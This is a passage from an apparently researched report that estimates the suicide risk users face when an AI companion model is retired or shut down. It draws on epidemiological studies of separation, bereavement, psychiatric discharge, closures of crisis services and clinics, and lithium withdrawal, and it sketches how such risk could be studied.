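They would also need a comparison group. OpenAI's business customers kept GPT-4o for longer, but they wouldn't make a good one, because people who use a chatbot on an employer's account probably differ from those who treat one as a partner. It would be better for a company to retire a model in two stages and choose at random which users lose it first. If the model were plainly dangerous, it would be wrong to keep half of the users on it for the sake of a study. But if the company planned to give notice anyway, the study would change only the order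 in which people lost access.

With 400,000 users in each group, a doubling of risk would mean about 9 deaths in 30 days among those who had lost the model and 5 among those who still had it. That difference could easily be chance. Suicide attempts would be a better measure. At the American ratio of about 45 attempts per death, there would be roughly 410 attempts in the first group and 210 in the second, enough to make a doubling, or even a 50% rise, obvious. The recorded counts would be lower because some attempts never reach a hospital, but they would still be far more informative than deaths alone.

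A study like this would require strict privacy protection because it would link people's intimate conversations to their medical records. An independent body could link the two and give researchers only the counts. At present, even a bereaved parent may not have access to their child's conversations. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages, because Character.AI's owner claimed they were trade secrets.

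## Suicide risk after a relationship ends or someone dies

Suicide risk rises several-fold in the first month after a partner leaves or dies. Researchers in Scandinavia and Switzerland have matched the dates of separations and deaths with the dates of suicides across whole countries, so this evidence is much stronger than any on AI companions. But the size of the rise depends on the comparison. Recently separated Norwegians were about 13 times as likely to die by suicide as married ones, while Swedes whose partner had just died had less than four times the risk they had a year earlier. The Swedish figure is the better guide to losing an AI companion, though probably only part of that increase applies.

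### Separation and divorce

*Marital status and suicide risk* (Næss, Mehlum and Qin, 2021) compared 11,051 adults who died by suicide in Norway between 1992 and 2012 with 185,685 living people of the same sex and age. After adjustment for income, education and background, separated people were 6.1 times as likely to die by suicide as married people, divorced people 3.4 times as likely, and widowed people 2.5 times as likely. For separated people, the risk was highest just after the couple filed for separation.

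| Time since filing for separation | Risk relative to married people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 12.8 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 31–92 days | 11.3 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| 93–183 days | 8.5 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| 184–365 days | 7.4 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| More than a year | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The ratios for men and women are close, but men already die by suicide more often, so a similar ratio means more extra deaths among men. The figures may also miss the days of highest risk, because Norwegian couples normally have to file and then live apart for a year before they can divorce, and some probably file weeks after the relationship has ended.

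Comparing separated people with married people mixes the shock of separating with the disadvantages of being single. Norwegians who had never married still had 2.9 times the suicide risk of married people. Comparing people who separated recently with people who separated more than a year ago can help isolate the shock. Dividing the recent group's figure (12.8) by the other group's (4.6) gives a ratio of about 2.8. This estimate is rough because people who stay separated for years without divorcing may be unusual.

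The Norwegian registers also had no information on mental illness, which can both end a marriage and lead to suicide. Stanley and colleagues, who studied American suicides (Psychiatric News, 2023), likewise say that mental health problems can lead to both relationship difficulties and suicide. They also suggest that an event such as deciding to divorce could lead someone with no plan to attempt suicide impulsively.

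Wyder, Ward and De Leo (2009), in *Separation as a suicide risk factor*, studied 6,062 suicides in Queensland, Australia. They found that separated people of both sexes had at least four times the risk of people with any other marital status. For males aged 15 to 24, the ratio was almost 92. That figure is probably very imprecise, because few males of that age have married and even fewer have separated. The researchers took the deaths from a suicide register and the population from a census, so any difference in how the two sources recorded separation would distort the ratio. Applying this ratio to teenagers who lose a chatbot would be a mistake.

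Other studies support a weaker version of the age pattern. *Suicidality in men following relationship breakdown* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 studies from 30 countries. Separated men had about twice the odds of suicide of divorced men, which again suggests that the danger is greatest early on. According to The Mental Elf's *When love breaks down*, a commentary on the review, separated men had 4.8 times the odds of married men, and the ratio was above eight for those aged 34 or younger. In Norway, however, separation seemed to raise the risk most in middle age.

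The review contains little about people who were never married to the partner they lost, although their break-ups may resemble losing an AI companion more closely than divorce does. The closest figure comes from an Australian survey of men. Men who had been through a relationship breakdown in the past year were almost twice as likely as other men to report recent suicidal thoughts, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS).

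Wilson and colleagues found that, compared with married men, separated or divorced men had 1.6 times the odds of suicidal ideation, while divorced men had 1.7 times the odds of a suicide attempt and 2.8 times the odds of dying by suicide. The three figures come from different sets of studies, and the one for attempts weakened when researchers adjusted for psychiatric illness. Still, the risk of suicide after a loss can apparently rise by more than ideation does. Any rise in deaths among companion users could therefore be larger than the uncertain rise in suicidal expression that Do and colleagues found on companion forums.

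### How much of the link is causal

Some divorced people might have attempted suicide even if they had stayed married, because unhappy or ill people may be more likely to divorce. Edwards, Ohlsson and colleagues (2023), in *Divorce and risk of suicide attempt*, tested this with records of 1.6 million Swedes who had married, about a quarter of whom divorced. Divorced people attempted suicide at 2.9 times the rate of married people, or about 1.7 times once the researchers adjusted for mental illness. In the first year after a divorce, the adjusted figure was between 2.2 and 2.9, depending on the group.

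They also compared relatives, who share genes and often a childhood home. If family background explained the whole link, a divorced person would be no more likely to attempt suicide than an identical twin who stayed married. The estimated ratio for identical twins was 1.7 to 2.3, which suggests that divorce itself causes some of the added risk. But there were few such twins, so these figures come from a model fitted to all types of relatives. They also don't account for mental illness that only one twin has.

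Suicide attempts began rising one or two years before the divorce and peaked in the year before it became official. Some attempts may have contributed to the divorce, since people who attempted suicide were also more likely to divorce later.

An app's closure is easier to study than a divorce in this respect, because a person's illness might cause a divorce, but a company doesn't decide when to close an app based on how any one user is coping. This advantage disappears when users leave on their own, and it is weaker when the company is responding to harm.

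Edwards and colleagues also found that people whose marriages had lasted less than about three years had 3.3 to 3.4 times the risk, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times for those whose marriages had lasted longest. More volatile people may have shorter marriages, or people may be relieved to leave a long, unhappy one. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that losing an AI companion is safe because the relationship lasted only a year or two.

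### The hours before an attempt

A case-crossover study compares each person with themselves at different times, so it can show whether a loss helps to trigger an attempt. For *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 349 patients in American hospitals, on average four days after a suicide attempt. They reconstructed with each patient the six hours before the attempt and the same six hours of the previous day.

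Negative events involving other people, such as a break-up, were more common in the hours before the attempt. Bagge, Glenn and Lee had found the same in 2013 with the same design. In the later study, drinking alcohol and talking about suicide were also more common before the attempt. Trouble with work, money or the law had no detectable link to attempts, but such events are probably so rare in any six hours that the study could have missed a real effect.

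The study can identify events that raise the risk of an attempt within hours, but not a loss that leaves someone in danger for a week, which limits its relevance to the withdrawal of AI companions. If a partner left on Monday and the attempt came on Thursday, the break-up would fall outside both periods being compared. Patients may also be more likely to remember a quarrel if it seems to explain what they did, and people who survive an attempt may differ from those who die.

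The kind of event seems to matter as well. *Interpersonal and targeted rejection life stressors are proximal risk factors* examined the day-by-day histories of 143 young adults who had recently been suicidal. Targeted rejection is rejection directed at a particular person, such as when a partner ends a relationship. More severe targeted rejection was associated with a higher chance of suicidal behaviour on the same day and the next, even after the researchers accounted for other stressful events and suicidal behaviour the day before.

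A shutdown isn't targeted in this sense because it affects every user, and many users blame the company instead of the companion. But when Replika's companions began refusing their users' advances in 2023, each user experienced a personal refusal, whatever the cause. Removing a feature might therefore be more dangerous in the short term than closing the app, even though the user loses less.

In *Suicide from intimate partner and other relationship conflicts*, Choi, Marti and Choi found that conflict with a partner had preceded 23.6% of 92,805 suicides by American adults between 2017 and 2019. Many people who don't die by suicide also have conflict with their partners, so without a comparison group this percentage doesn't show how much such conflict raises the risk.

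### After a partner's death

*Suicide after bereavement* (Ajdacic-Gross, Ring and colleagues, 2008) linked the death records of Swiss couples. Of 453,200 people widowed between 1987 and 2004, 366 died by suicide within a year of their loss. The rate in the first week was about 22 times the Swiss baseline. It fell to about four times for the rest of the first month and 3.5 times for the rest of the year.

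The figure of 22 is probably too high, because the researchers compared widowed people, most of them elderly, with a baseline for the whole population, and older Swiss people have a higher suicide rate. Comparing each age and sex group with its own baseline gives a ratio of about 15. This calculation uses a baseline of 19.7 per 100,000 for older women. The paper gives 39.7, but that appears to be a misprint, because the rate for both sexes together is 31.7 and the other figures imply 19.7. In the published results, the risk for widows over 60 returns to normal within weeks, but with the lower baseline it stays almost twice as high as usual for the rest of the year.

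In the first week, widowed people under 60 had 87 times the baseline risk of suicide, but only 11 of them died by suicide. Among all the widowed people, 36 died by suicide in the first week, or about one in 12,600. Most of the year's suicides (300 of 366) came after the first month because the risk stayed moderately high for much longer.

Ajdacic-Gross and colleagues suspect that many of the first-week suicides were rash acts, and that preventing them would take different measures from those that help after months of grief. They point out that widowed people meet undertakers, priests and often a doctor in the days after a death, any of whom could notice someone in danger. Users don't have similar meetings when an app closes.

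*Death of a Close Relative and the Risk of Suicide in Sweden* (Mogensen, Möller and colleagues, 2016) examined 31,059 people who died by suicide. It compared whether a close relative had died in a given period before the suicide with whether one had died in the same period a year earlier. In the month before the suicide, 140 people had lost a close relative, compared with 79 in the same month a year earlier, which gives a relative risk of 1.8 (140/79). These counts exclude people bereaved in both periods, who don't affect the estimate. More than half of the excess came from relatives' deaths in the week before the suicide, for which the counts were 48 and 14.

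| Who died | Relative risk of suicide in the first month (95% interval) | In the first half-year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 3.6 (2.0–6.6) | 1.8 (1.4–2.3) |
| Child | 1.8 (0.6–5.4) | 1.7 (1.0–2.9) |
| Sibling | 1.3 (0.6–2.8) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Parent | 1.3 (0.9–1.9) | 1.1 (1.0–1.3) |

The rise in risk after a partner's death was similar for men and women. Too few people aged 10 to 24 had lost a relative of any kind for their result to be informative. The Swedish estimate is well below the Swiss one, perhaps because the Swedish study compared each person with themselves at other times. Even with that design, some of the rise could come from what happened before the death, such as months spent nursing a dying partner.

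Danish data suggest that bereavement moderately raises the risk of self-harm and suicide. *Investigating risk of self-harm and suicide on anniversaries after bereavement by suicide* (Pitman, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) included 9,933 people who harmed themselves or died by suicide within five years of losing a partner or close relative to causes other than suicide. Self-harm and suicide were about twice as frequent in the first 30 days after the death as in ordinary later periods. They rose by at most 4% around anniversaries and the dead person's birthdays in the main analysis. If losing an AI companion follows the same pattern, the week of the closure needs far more attention than its anniversary.

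In these studies, suicide risk peaked in the first week after a spouse's death and then dropped sharply, but after a separation it was almost as high in the second and third months as in the first. Part of this difference must come from using the filing date for separations, which blurs any early peak. The risk may also last longer because a separated couple could still reunite, so the loss isn't final. If so, companion shutdowns might resemble bereavement, with a short peak, and model retirements might resemble separation, with a longer period of risk while users try to get the old companion back. No study of companions has followed users closely enough to test this.

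### When the death was a suicide

Suicide risk also varies with how a relationship ends. *Effects of suicide bereavement on mental health and suicide risk* (Pitman, Osborn and colleagues, 2014), a review of 57 studies, found a higher risk of suicide among people whose partner had died by suicide and among mothers who had lost an adult child to suicide. Relatives bereaved by suicide also reported more rejection and shame than people bereaved by other violent deaths.

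In the Danish cohort study *The role of depression and use of alcohol and other drugs*, 0.80% of people whose partner died by suicide later died by suicide themselves, compared with 0.39% of those whose partner died of something else. After adjustment for earlier self-harm, illness and other differences, the risk was 59% higher for those whose partner died by suicide. *Risks of suicide among family members of suicide victims* reports a wider gap in South Korea. Of every 100,000 men whose wives had died by suicide, 2,457 later died by suicide, compared with 777 of every 100,000 whose wives had died in other ways. The South Korean figures are unadjusted.

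Losing a chatbot doesn't expose its user to a suicide, so this extra risk shouldn't apply directly, though it could arise if another user dies by suicide and the news spreads. Users might feel the same shame, and someone embarrassed to be grieving for software may be slow to ask for help.

### Pets and television characters

Most users' bond with a companion is probably weaker than a bond with a spouse. In the Swedish study, the death of a parent or sibling had at most a small effect on suicide, although these are close relationships. The researchers note that younger people may be more sensitive to a parent's death. Even so, adults often grieve deeply for a parent, so the result suggests that grief is not a reliable measure of suicide risk.

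Losing a pet is in some ways a closer comparison to losing an AI companion, because the owner loses daily company but has no shared finances or custody dispute to settle. Replika users expected to mourn a pet somewhat more than their companion. None of the register studies above covered pets, so they can't show whether a pet's death affects suicide risk.

People also form one-sided attachments, called parasocial relationships, to celebrities and fictional characters. Eyal and Cohen (2006) surveyed students after the final episode of the television series *Friends* and found that those most attached to their favourite character were the most distressed. Lonelier students also tended to be more upset. The study measured distress, not suicidal thoughts. It also probably understates what a companion user might feel, since a television character never replied to viewers or remembered how their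 day had gone.

### The interpersonal theory of suicide

The psychologist Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory of suicide offers a way to judge which parts of losing a person also occur when someone loses an AI companion. According to the theory, people come to want to die when they feel both that they are alone and belong nowhere (thwarted belongingness) and that others would be better off without them (perceived burdensomeness), and neither feeling seems likely to change. In this theory, they will make a serious attempt only if earlier experience has also weakened the fear of pain and death that normally protects people (acquired capability).

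Losing an AI companion could increase thwarted belongingness, especially in someone who had nobody else to confide in. The best evidence that belongingness matters after a loss comes from *The Broken Heart*, which compared 60 recently widowed people with 60 married people. The widowed group had more suicidal thoughts, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for emotional loneliness. People with more social support had fewer suicidal thoughts in both groups, but the link was no stronger among the widowed. Friends and forums may therefore help a grieving user without replacing the companion. The study was small, though, and loneliness could result from despair as well as cause it.

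Burdensomeness seems less likely to follow the loss of a chatbot. A divorced father may believe that his children are better off without him, but an app's closure gives its user no new reason to feel like a burden. It could still have an indirect effect, because some users confide in a chatbot to avoid troubling anyone, and without it they would have to turn to people or keep quiet. In the study by Bagge and colleagues, both feelings intensified in the hours before an attempt, but burdensomeness was the stronger warning sign. When the researchers analysed all the thoughts together, only burdensomeness and having no reason to live still stood out.

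A withdrawal doesn't change a person's acquired capability either. If the theory is right, losing a companion would be dangerous mainly for people who already feel like a burden and have harmed themselves or attempted suicide before. About 65% of the patients in Bagge and colleagues' study had made an earlier attempt.

The theory may be incomplete. In *A mixed methods longitudinal case study*, staff at a British service identified thwarted belongingness in 57% of men in suicidal crisis and burdensomeness in 64%. If both feelings are necessary, these percentages should be close to 100. Staff may not have recorded every case, but some men may also have reached a crisis for another reason, such as feeling trapped.

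### What carries over to companions

Several risk factors for suicide after a break-up have no equivalent when an AI companion is withdrawn. *Mapping Men’s Mental Health Help-Seeking After an Intimate Partner Relationship Break-Up* describes how isolation, estrangement from children and the division of assets can combine to raise men's risk. People who lose an AI companion don't lose a home, half of their income or time with their children, and they have no court case to fight. They can also often start a similar relationship that evening, though many say it isn't the same.

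It is hard to tell how much of the human risk comes from these practical losses. Næss and colleagues adjusted for income, but only for the year before the suicide, and had no data on custody or on who ended the marriage. A spouse's death involves no custody battle and usually no legal conflict, yet the risk in the first week is very high. Bagge and colleagues found that trouble between people stood out in the last hours, while legal and financial trouble did not. Both findings suggest that practical losses aren't the main cause of the early peak, though they may do more to keep the risk high in later months.

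Isolation and the loss of a confidant also affect companion users, and may be worse for some of them. A widower usually still has other people who know him well, but a user with no close friends may have had only the companion to talk to at night. Wilson and colleagues found that loneliness, unemployment and difficulty controlling emotions were among the factors associated with suicidality in men after a break-up. People with these problems may also be more likely to rely on a companion.

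Such users may also be at higher risk to begin with, especially if they are single and poor. In Norway, unmarried men on low incomes were 7.4 times as likely to die by suicide as married men on high incomes, and for women the ratio was 10.1.

### A range for the transferred risk

No study has measured suicide after the loss of an AI companion, so the estimates below are a judgement. They start from the Swedish figure for the first month after a partner's death, a relative risk of 3.6, which is 2.6 above the ordinary risk of 1. The estimates depend on what share of this excess would also follow the loss of an AI companion.

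The excess risk after a parent's death was 0.33, about an eighth of the excess after a partner's death, and could easily be zero. It is a reasonable dividing line between most users and those who regard their companion as a partner. Replika users in one survey rated their companion as closer than a close friend but less close than a close relative, so for most users the excess risk after losing a companion is probably between zero and an eighth of the excess after a partner's death. For someone who regards the companion as a partner and has few other people, the share could plausibly be between an eighth and a half. It is unlikely to be much more than half on average, because a partner's death also takes away practical help and often decades of shared life.

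| Who loses the companion | Share of the human excess (judgement) | Relative risk in the first month | Extra suicides per 100,000 users in that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | None to an eighth | 1.0–1.3 | 0–0.4 |
| Users with a partner-like bond and few other people | An eighth to a half | 1.3–2.3 | 0.4–1.5 |

The last column assumes the earlier rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year. If the isolated group started at five times that rate, withdrawal would cause about two to eight extra deaths per 100,000 of them. The upper figures are especially uncertain because the Swedish estimate for a partner's death has a wide interval. If half of the excess risk carried over, the relative risk could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.8.

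If 100,000 of the 800,000 people who may have lost GPT-4o belonged to the isolated group, and everyone started at the ordinary suicide rate, the retirement would have caused between zero and four extra suicides in the first month, in addition to the nine expected anyway. This range covers only the effect of the loss, so any benefit from removing a harmful model would have to be subtracted.

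## Suicide risk after care or a support service stops

People who have just left a psychiatric hospital die by suicide at more than 100 times the worldwide rate, but much of that danger comes from the illness they were admitted for. Studies of hospital and clinic closures have found modest increases in suicide or none. When the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted much in-person care in 2020, suicides did not rise in most of the countries studied. These findings give less reason than the research on losing a partner to expect acute danger from losing an AI companion, though few of these studies looked at people who lost their only support.

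### Leaving a psychiatric hospital

Daniel Chung and colleagues (2017) pooled 100 studies of patients who had left psychiatric facilities. They counted 17,857 suicides over about 4.7 million person-years, according to Healio's *Suicide risk highest within 3 months of psychiatric discharge* (2017). A person-year is one person followed for a year, or 12 people followed for a month each. The pooled rate was 484 suicides per 100,000 person-years. UNSW, the Australian university that led the research, said this was 44 times the global rate.

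About one patient in 1,800 dies by suicide in the first week after discharge. This is a rate of about 2,950 per 100,000 person-years, which means that about 3% of patients would die by suicide if the risk stayed that high for a whole year. Rates per person-year can mislead when they describe such a short period, because readers may take the 3% as the share of patients who die that week.

The first-week and first-month rates below come from earlier meta-analyses, as summarised in the Swedish study *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*. The three-month rate comes from Chung and colleagues, as reported by NEJM.

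| Time since discharge | Suicides per 100,000 person-years | Suicides per 100,000 patients in that period | Suicides per 100,000 people worldwide in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 2,950 | 57 | 0.2 |
| First month | 2,060 | 170 | 1 |
| First three months | 1,132 | 280 | 3 |

The rates behind these averages differ widely between countries. Healio cites an American study that found 178 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first three months, less than a sixth of the pooled rate.

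Suicide risk is highest in the first days after care stops, but it continues after that. *Early Post-Discharge Suicide in Mental Health Patients* covers 20 years of deaths in England and Wales, where 826 patients died by suicide within a week of discharge. Of these, 428 died in the first three days (about 143 per day) and 398 in the next four (about 100 per day). The pattern is similar after a partner's death.

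### Illness or the loss of care

Studies that followed patients for more than ten years after discharge still found 277 suicides per 100,000 person-years, about 24 times the global rate. Leaving a ward can hardly explain deaths many years later, and illness and difficult lives probably account for most of the long-term excess.

Comparing recently discharged patients with those who left hospital longer ago removes some of the effect of long-term illness. The rate in the first month is about four times the rate between one and five years after discharge (2,060 against 494), which is close to the relative risk of 3.6 in the month after a partner's death in the Swedish study. But this ratio must overstate the effect of losing care, because patients are also closest to their crisis in the first month. Discharge may also coincide with a change of medication or a transfer to another service, either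 of which could add risk.

People can also leave hospital without losing psychiatric care. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings* (Wang, Swaraj and colleagues) pooled studies of people who went home from emergency departments or general wards after suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their suicide rate was 483 per 100,000 person-years, almost the same as after psychiatric discharge. This suggests that suicide risk depends more on the crisis than on the kind of care that ends.

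The two groups differ, however, because everyone in the analysis by Wang and colleagues had been suicidal, while many psychiatric patients had been admitted for other reasons. UNSW reported that the rate was more than four times higher among psychiatric patients admitted with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those patients therefore had a higher rate than the people sent home from general hospitals, perhaps because they lost more support, or because doctors had admitted the people in most danger.

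A Norwegian study, *Risk of suicide after hospitalizations due to acute physical health conditions*, also suggests that existing psychiatric illness matters a great deal. In its youngest age group, the hazard ratio for suicide (a measure of relative risk) in the four weeks after discharge was 43 for people who had recently been in contact with a psychiatric hospital and 3.5 for those who hadn't. These patients had been in hospital for physical illnesses, so the end of psychiatric treatment is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

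The best evidence that leaving care affects suicide risk is the lower rate among patients still on the ward. *Contact With Mental Health Services Prior to Suicide* cites a rate of 147 suicides per 100,000 inpatient-years, about a twentieth of the rate in the first week after discharge. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but worsening illness can't explain a difference that large. Wards supervise patients day and night, and much of the increase probably comes from losing that protection. AI companions don't provide such supervision, so withdrawing one can't remove it.

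It is also unclear whether hospital admission lowers the risk of suicide for most patients. Berge, Gerle and Lindström (2026), in *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden*, describe two recent American studies of people treated after suicidal behaviour. One found no clear overall benefit from hospitalisation after adjusting for other differences. The other found that hospitalisation might help some high-risk groups but have no effect on others, or even harm them. If the effects of AI companions vary as much between users, withdrawing one could endanger some users and protect others while average risk barely changes.

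### Fewer beds and clinics

Berge and colleagues studied 20 Swedish counties from 2015 to 2024, as the number of psychiatric beds fell from 30.6 to 24.2 per 100,000 people. Comparing each county with itself over time, they found suicide rates were 7.6% lower for every ten additional beds per 100,000 people (interval 3% to 12%). If the beds caused the difference, restoring the 2015 level would prevent about 80 suicides a year in Sweden.

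This effect is modest and uncertain. The interval included no effect when the researchers either left out Stockholm or used only the years before the pandemic. The link was also weaker for deaths that officials classified as certain suicides than for deaths of undetermined intent, some of which may not have been suicides. Changes in the total psychiatric budget, or in the share spent on outpatient care, had no detectable link with suicide.

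Research elsewhere has had mixed results. Berge and colleagues cite an American study covering 1982 to 1998 that found more suicides in states that cut public psychiatric beds, especially where there was little community care. Another American study, covering 1999 to 2013, found no such link within states, and a study of Hong Kong found none either. In Finland, suicide fell in several groups of patients as beds closed.

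One possible reason for the disagreement is that cuts do no harm until a service runs short. Atkinson, Page and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Reducing Psychiatric Beds on Suicide Rates*, found such a threshold in a computer simulation, at roughly 25 beds per 100,000 people. That number shouldn't be applied to other places, because it depended on local conditions and on the designers' assumptions about patients. A similar threshold is still plausible for AI companions, since a person may come to little harm from losing one of several sources of support but be in danger if they lose the last one.

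Italy closed its asylums far more drastically under Law 180 of 1978, the Basaglia Law, which was meant to replace them with community care. Ronchetti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2020), in *The quantification of the psychiatric revolution*, found that after the law suicides rose by 29% among people aged 15 to 44 and by 45% among those aged 45 to 74. But the law applied to the whole country at once, so other changes in Italy at the time could have contributed.

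The researchers therefore also tested whether suicides rose more in regions that closed a larger share of their asylums. They did among people aged 15 to 44 (31%, interval 4% to 65%), and slightly among men. The researchers detected no link among women or older people, even though suicides had risen more in the older group after the law, so something besides the closures probably contributed to the rise.

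Ronchetti and colleagues' final check is less reassuring than they suggest. They treat nine regions as having had no closures, and suicides did not clearly rise there. But by their own account, two of the nine, Tuscany and Lazio, closed every asylum in 1978, and two others closed some. If sudden closure was the cause, suicides should have risen in those four regions. Differences in the quality of the new community services might explain why some regions coped better, but the researchers had no data on this.

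Outpatient clinics are a closer comparison to AI companions than asylums are, because their clients live at home and go there for help. In the United States, the number of community mental health centres fell by 14% between 2014 and 2017, while the suicide rate rose by almost 10%. *Changes in community mental health services availability and suicide mortality* (Hung, Busch and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the closures might account for 263 additional deaths, or about 6% of the national increase, though the uncertainty interval just included no effect. States also varied widely. California lost a third of its centres and its suicide rate barely changed, while Texas gained centres and its rate rose.

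All of these studies count suicides in a whole population, most of whom never used the service. Most also measure a gradual decline in services, in which few people lose care they are already receiving and many more fail to get it later. When a companion is withdrawn, all its users lose it on the same day. The small effects in these studies are therefore weak evidence that withdrawal is safe for the people who relied on a companion most.

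### The 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth

The American crisis line 988 used to let LGBTQ+ people under 25 press 3 to reach a counsellor trained to help them. In June 2025 SAMHSA announced that this option would end on 17 July, saying it no longer wanted to "silo" these services. General counsellors would still answer, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline to Eliminate Specialized LGBTQ+ Option* (2025).

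This closure resembles a model retirement more than a shutdown, because the number still worked but someone else answered. The Trevor Project, a nonprofit that had handled about half of the option's contacts, also kept its own round-the-clock service open, as HealthDay's *Trump administration to end lifeline for LGBTQ youth this July* reported. The option had received nearly 10% of 988's contacts, according to NHPR's *Trump administration ends 988 Lifeline's special service for LGBTQ+ young people* (2025), and its use was still growing when it closed, according to KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026).

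Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of how the closure affected suicides or suicide attempts. The nearest evidence concerns who used such services and whether they would have sought help elsewhere. The Trevor Project's *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People* found that 26% of young people who had used a crisis service had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 10% of those who had used only other kinds of counselling. The Trevor Project also cites a 2019 study of people who had used a similar LGBTQ+ crisis service, in which 26% said they would not have contacted another helpline if the service had not existed, and 48% were unsure.

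Those answers are hypothetical, and someone in a crisis might call a general line after all. But they suggest that people may not use a replacement service. The same may be true when a company replaces one AI companion with another.

National statistics can't show whether closing the 988 line for LGBTQ+ youth affected suicides among them. NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026) reported about 49,000 suicides in provisional data for 2025, a slight rise after two years of decline. That total covers all ages, the line was closed for only five and a half months of that year, and American death certificates don't normally record sexual orientation.

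There is better evidence on the launch of the 988 hotline in 2022. Vishal Patel and colleagues (2026) found that suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower than expected after the launch. That is nearly 4,400 fewer deaths in two and a half years, according to *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026). The reductions were larger in states where more people used the line.

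The Miami Herald reported that Patel's group became curious about the 988 line's effect after its LGBTQ+ option closed, but the group's study didn't measure the effect of the closure. Experts told the newspaper that 988's effect was hard to separate from those of the pandemic's end and other prevention programmes that began around the same time. Even if the launch did save lives, closing one part of the line wouldn't necessarily cause a proportionate loss of life, since most of it stayed open.

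The option returned at the end of September 2026, so researchers can now study the closure properly. They could compare emergency visits for self-harm among people under 25 with those among people aged 25 to 34, who were always too old for the option. If visits by the younger group rose during the 14 months without it and fell again once it returned, coincidence would be a less likely explanation than it would be for a rise alone.

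### Therapy chatbots

Woebot, a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its closure would be a closer comparison to the withdrawal of an AI companion than the closure of a crisis line, because its users came for help with their mental health and returned to the same program many times. But no data appear to have been published on how they fared afterwards, or on how users of other closed therapy apps fared.

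An app that regularly asks users about their mood would have good records up to the day it closes, but none after that. To learn what happened next, the company would have to ask users before closing whether researchers could contact them. This would cost little, and the research would follow people who had sought treatment, among whom suicidal crises are probably more common than among companion users in general.

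### The first months of the pandemic

In spring 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic closed clinics and kept people away from their friends, and many experts feared that suicides would rise. In *Suicide trends in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Pirkis, John and colleagues (2021) collected monthly suicide figures from 21 countries, though for some countries the figures covered only certain regions. They used the earlier trend to estimate how many suicides to expect between April and July 2020. They found no clear increase in any country or region, and clearly fewer suicides than expected in 12 of them. Japan had 6% fewer and New Zealand 21% fewer.

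Pirkis and colleagues suggest that additional mental health services and financial support may have protected people. Many therapists also moved to phone or video, so patients could keep the same therapist. Hardship may also be easier to bear when everyone shares it. People who lose an AI companion may lack that comfort, since others often don't recognise their grief.

Timing may also have hidden some of the harm. Earlier reviews of epidemics, cited by Pirkis and colleagues, suggest that suicide can fall at first and rise later. The NHS's *Suicide trends in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises a commentary that warned suicides can lag behind social and economic disruption. *Have Deaths of Despair Risen during the COVID-19 Pandemic?* reports that suicides in Japan fell for the first three months and then increased.

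A later meta-analysis, *Suicide rates before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, covered 34 countries or regions up to June 2021. The pooled suicide rate was 11.4 per 100,000 before the pandemic and 10.7 during it. Both figures have wide intervals because countries differ so much, and the comparison could therefore miss a moderate change. The rate rose by about a third in Nepal and by 60% in Thailand.

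A stable national total can also hide a rise in one group. Ryu, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in suicide deaths before and after the COVID-19 outbreak in Korea*, found no overall increase, but more suicides than expected among women and people under 34. The same could be true of people whose care stopped. If they made up 1% of a population and were five times as likely as everyone else to die by suicide, a doubling of their risk after losing care would raise the national total by only about 5%. That would be too small to detect in many of the regions Pirkis and colleagues studied.

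The pandemic is therefore good evidence that widespread distress and isolation needn't quickly lead to more suicides in a population, but much weaker evidence about patients who lost their therapist and found no substitute.

### When a companion is the only support

An AI companion is rarely its user's formal treatment, and most users are not recovering from a psychiatric crisis, so the suicide rates of discharged patients do not apply to them. Those rates are four times as high in the first month after discharge as in later years, but much of that difference reflects recent illness and the end of supervision. It therefore does not justify raising the earlier estimate for companions (a relative risk of 1.0 to 1.3 for most users, and up to 2.3 for isolated users with a partner-like bond).

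Some companion users have recently left a psychiatric ward, however, and for them even a small relative increase in risk would matter. If losing a companion raised suicide risk by 30% for a month, there would be about 0.35 extra deaths per 100,000 users at the ordinary American rate, but about 50 per 100,000 among users discharged within the past month. No company has published how many of its users were recently discharged, and psychiatrists wouldn't know which of their patients use companions without asking.

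It is also unclear how many users have no other support. Researchers could ask them whether they would turn to anyone else if the service didn't exist, a question used in the 2019 helpline study. They would need to ask before a withdrawal is announced, because afterwards users might exaggerate their dependence to try to save the companion.

The withdrawal of an AI companion would be easier to study than hospital discharge or divorce because its date doesn't depend on how any one user is coping. Doctors decide when to discharge a patient partly by how well the patient seems, and some patients leave because they are angry or have given up on treatment. After a shutdown, researchers could check whether self-harm rose more among users who had nobody than among users who had a clinician.

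## Sudden and gradual endings compared

A gradual ending isn't reliably safer than a sudden one. Patients who took two weeks or more to stop lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, had about half the early suicidal risk of those who stopped faster. But patients who slowly cut down on opioid painkillers had slightly more suicidal crises than those who stayed on the same dose. Nobody appears to have compared how sudden and gradual endings of AI companions affect suicidal behaviour, so the case for staged transitions depends largely on how well these drug findings apply to AI companions.

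### Lithium

*History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment* (2025) describes a study by Ross Baldessarini, Leonardo Tondo and their colleagues of 360 patients with bipolar disorder before, during and after lithium treatment. Suicides and life-threatening attempts were 6.4 times less frequent during treatment than before it. Within several months of stopping, the rate of suicidal acts rose 20-fold, then fell back to its level before treatment. The early risk was twice as high among patients who stopped in less than 14 days as among those who took longer.

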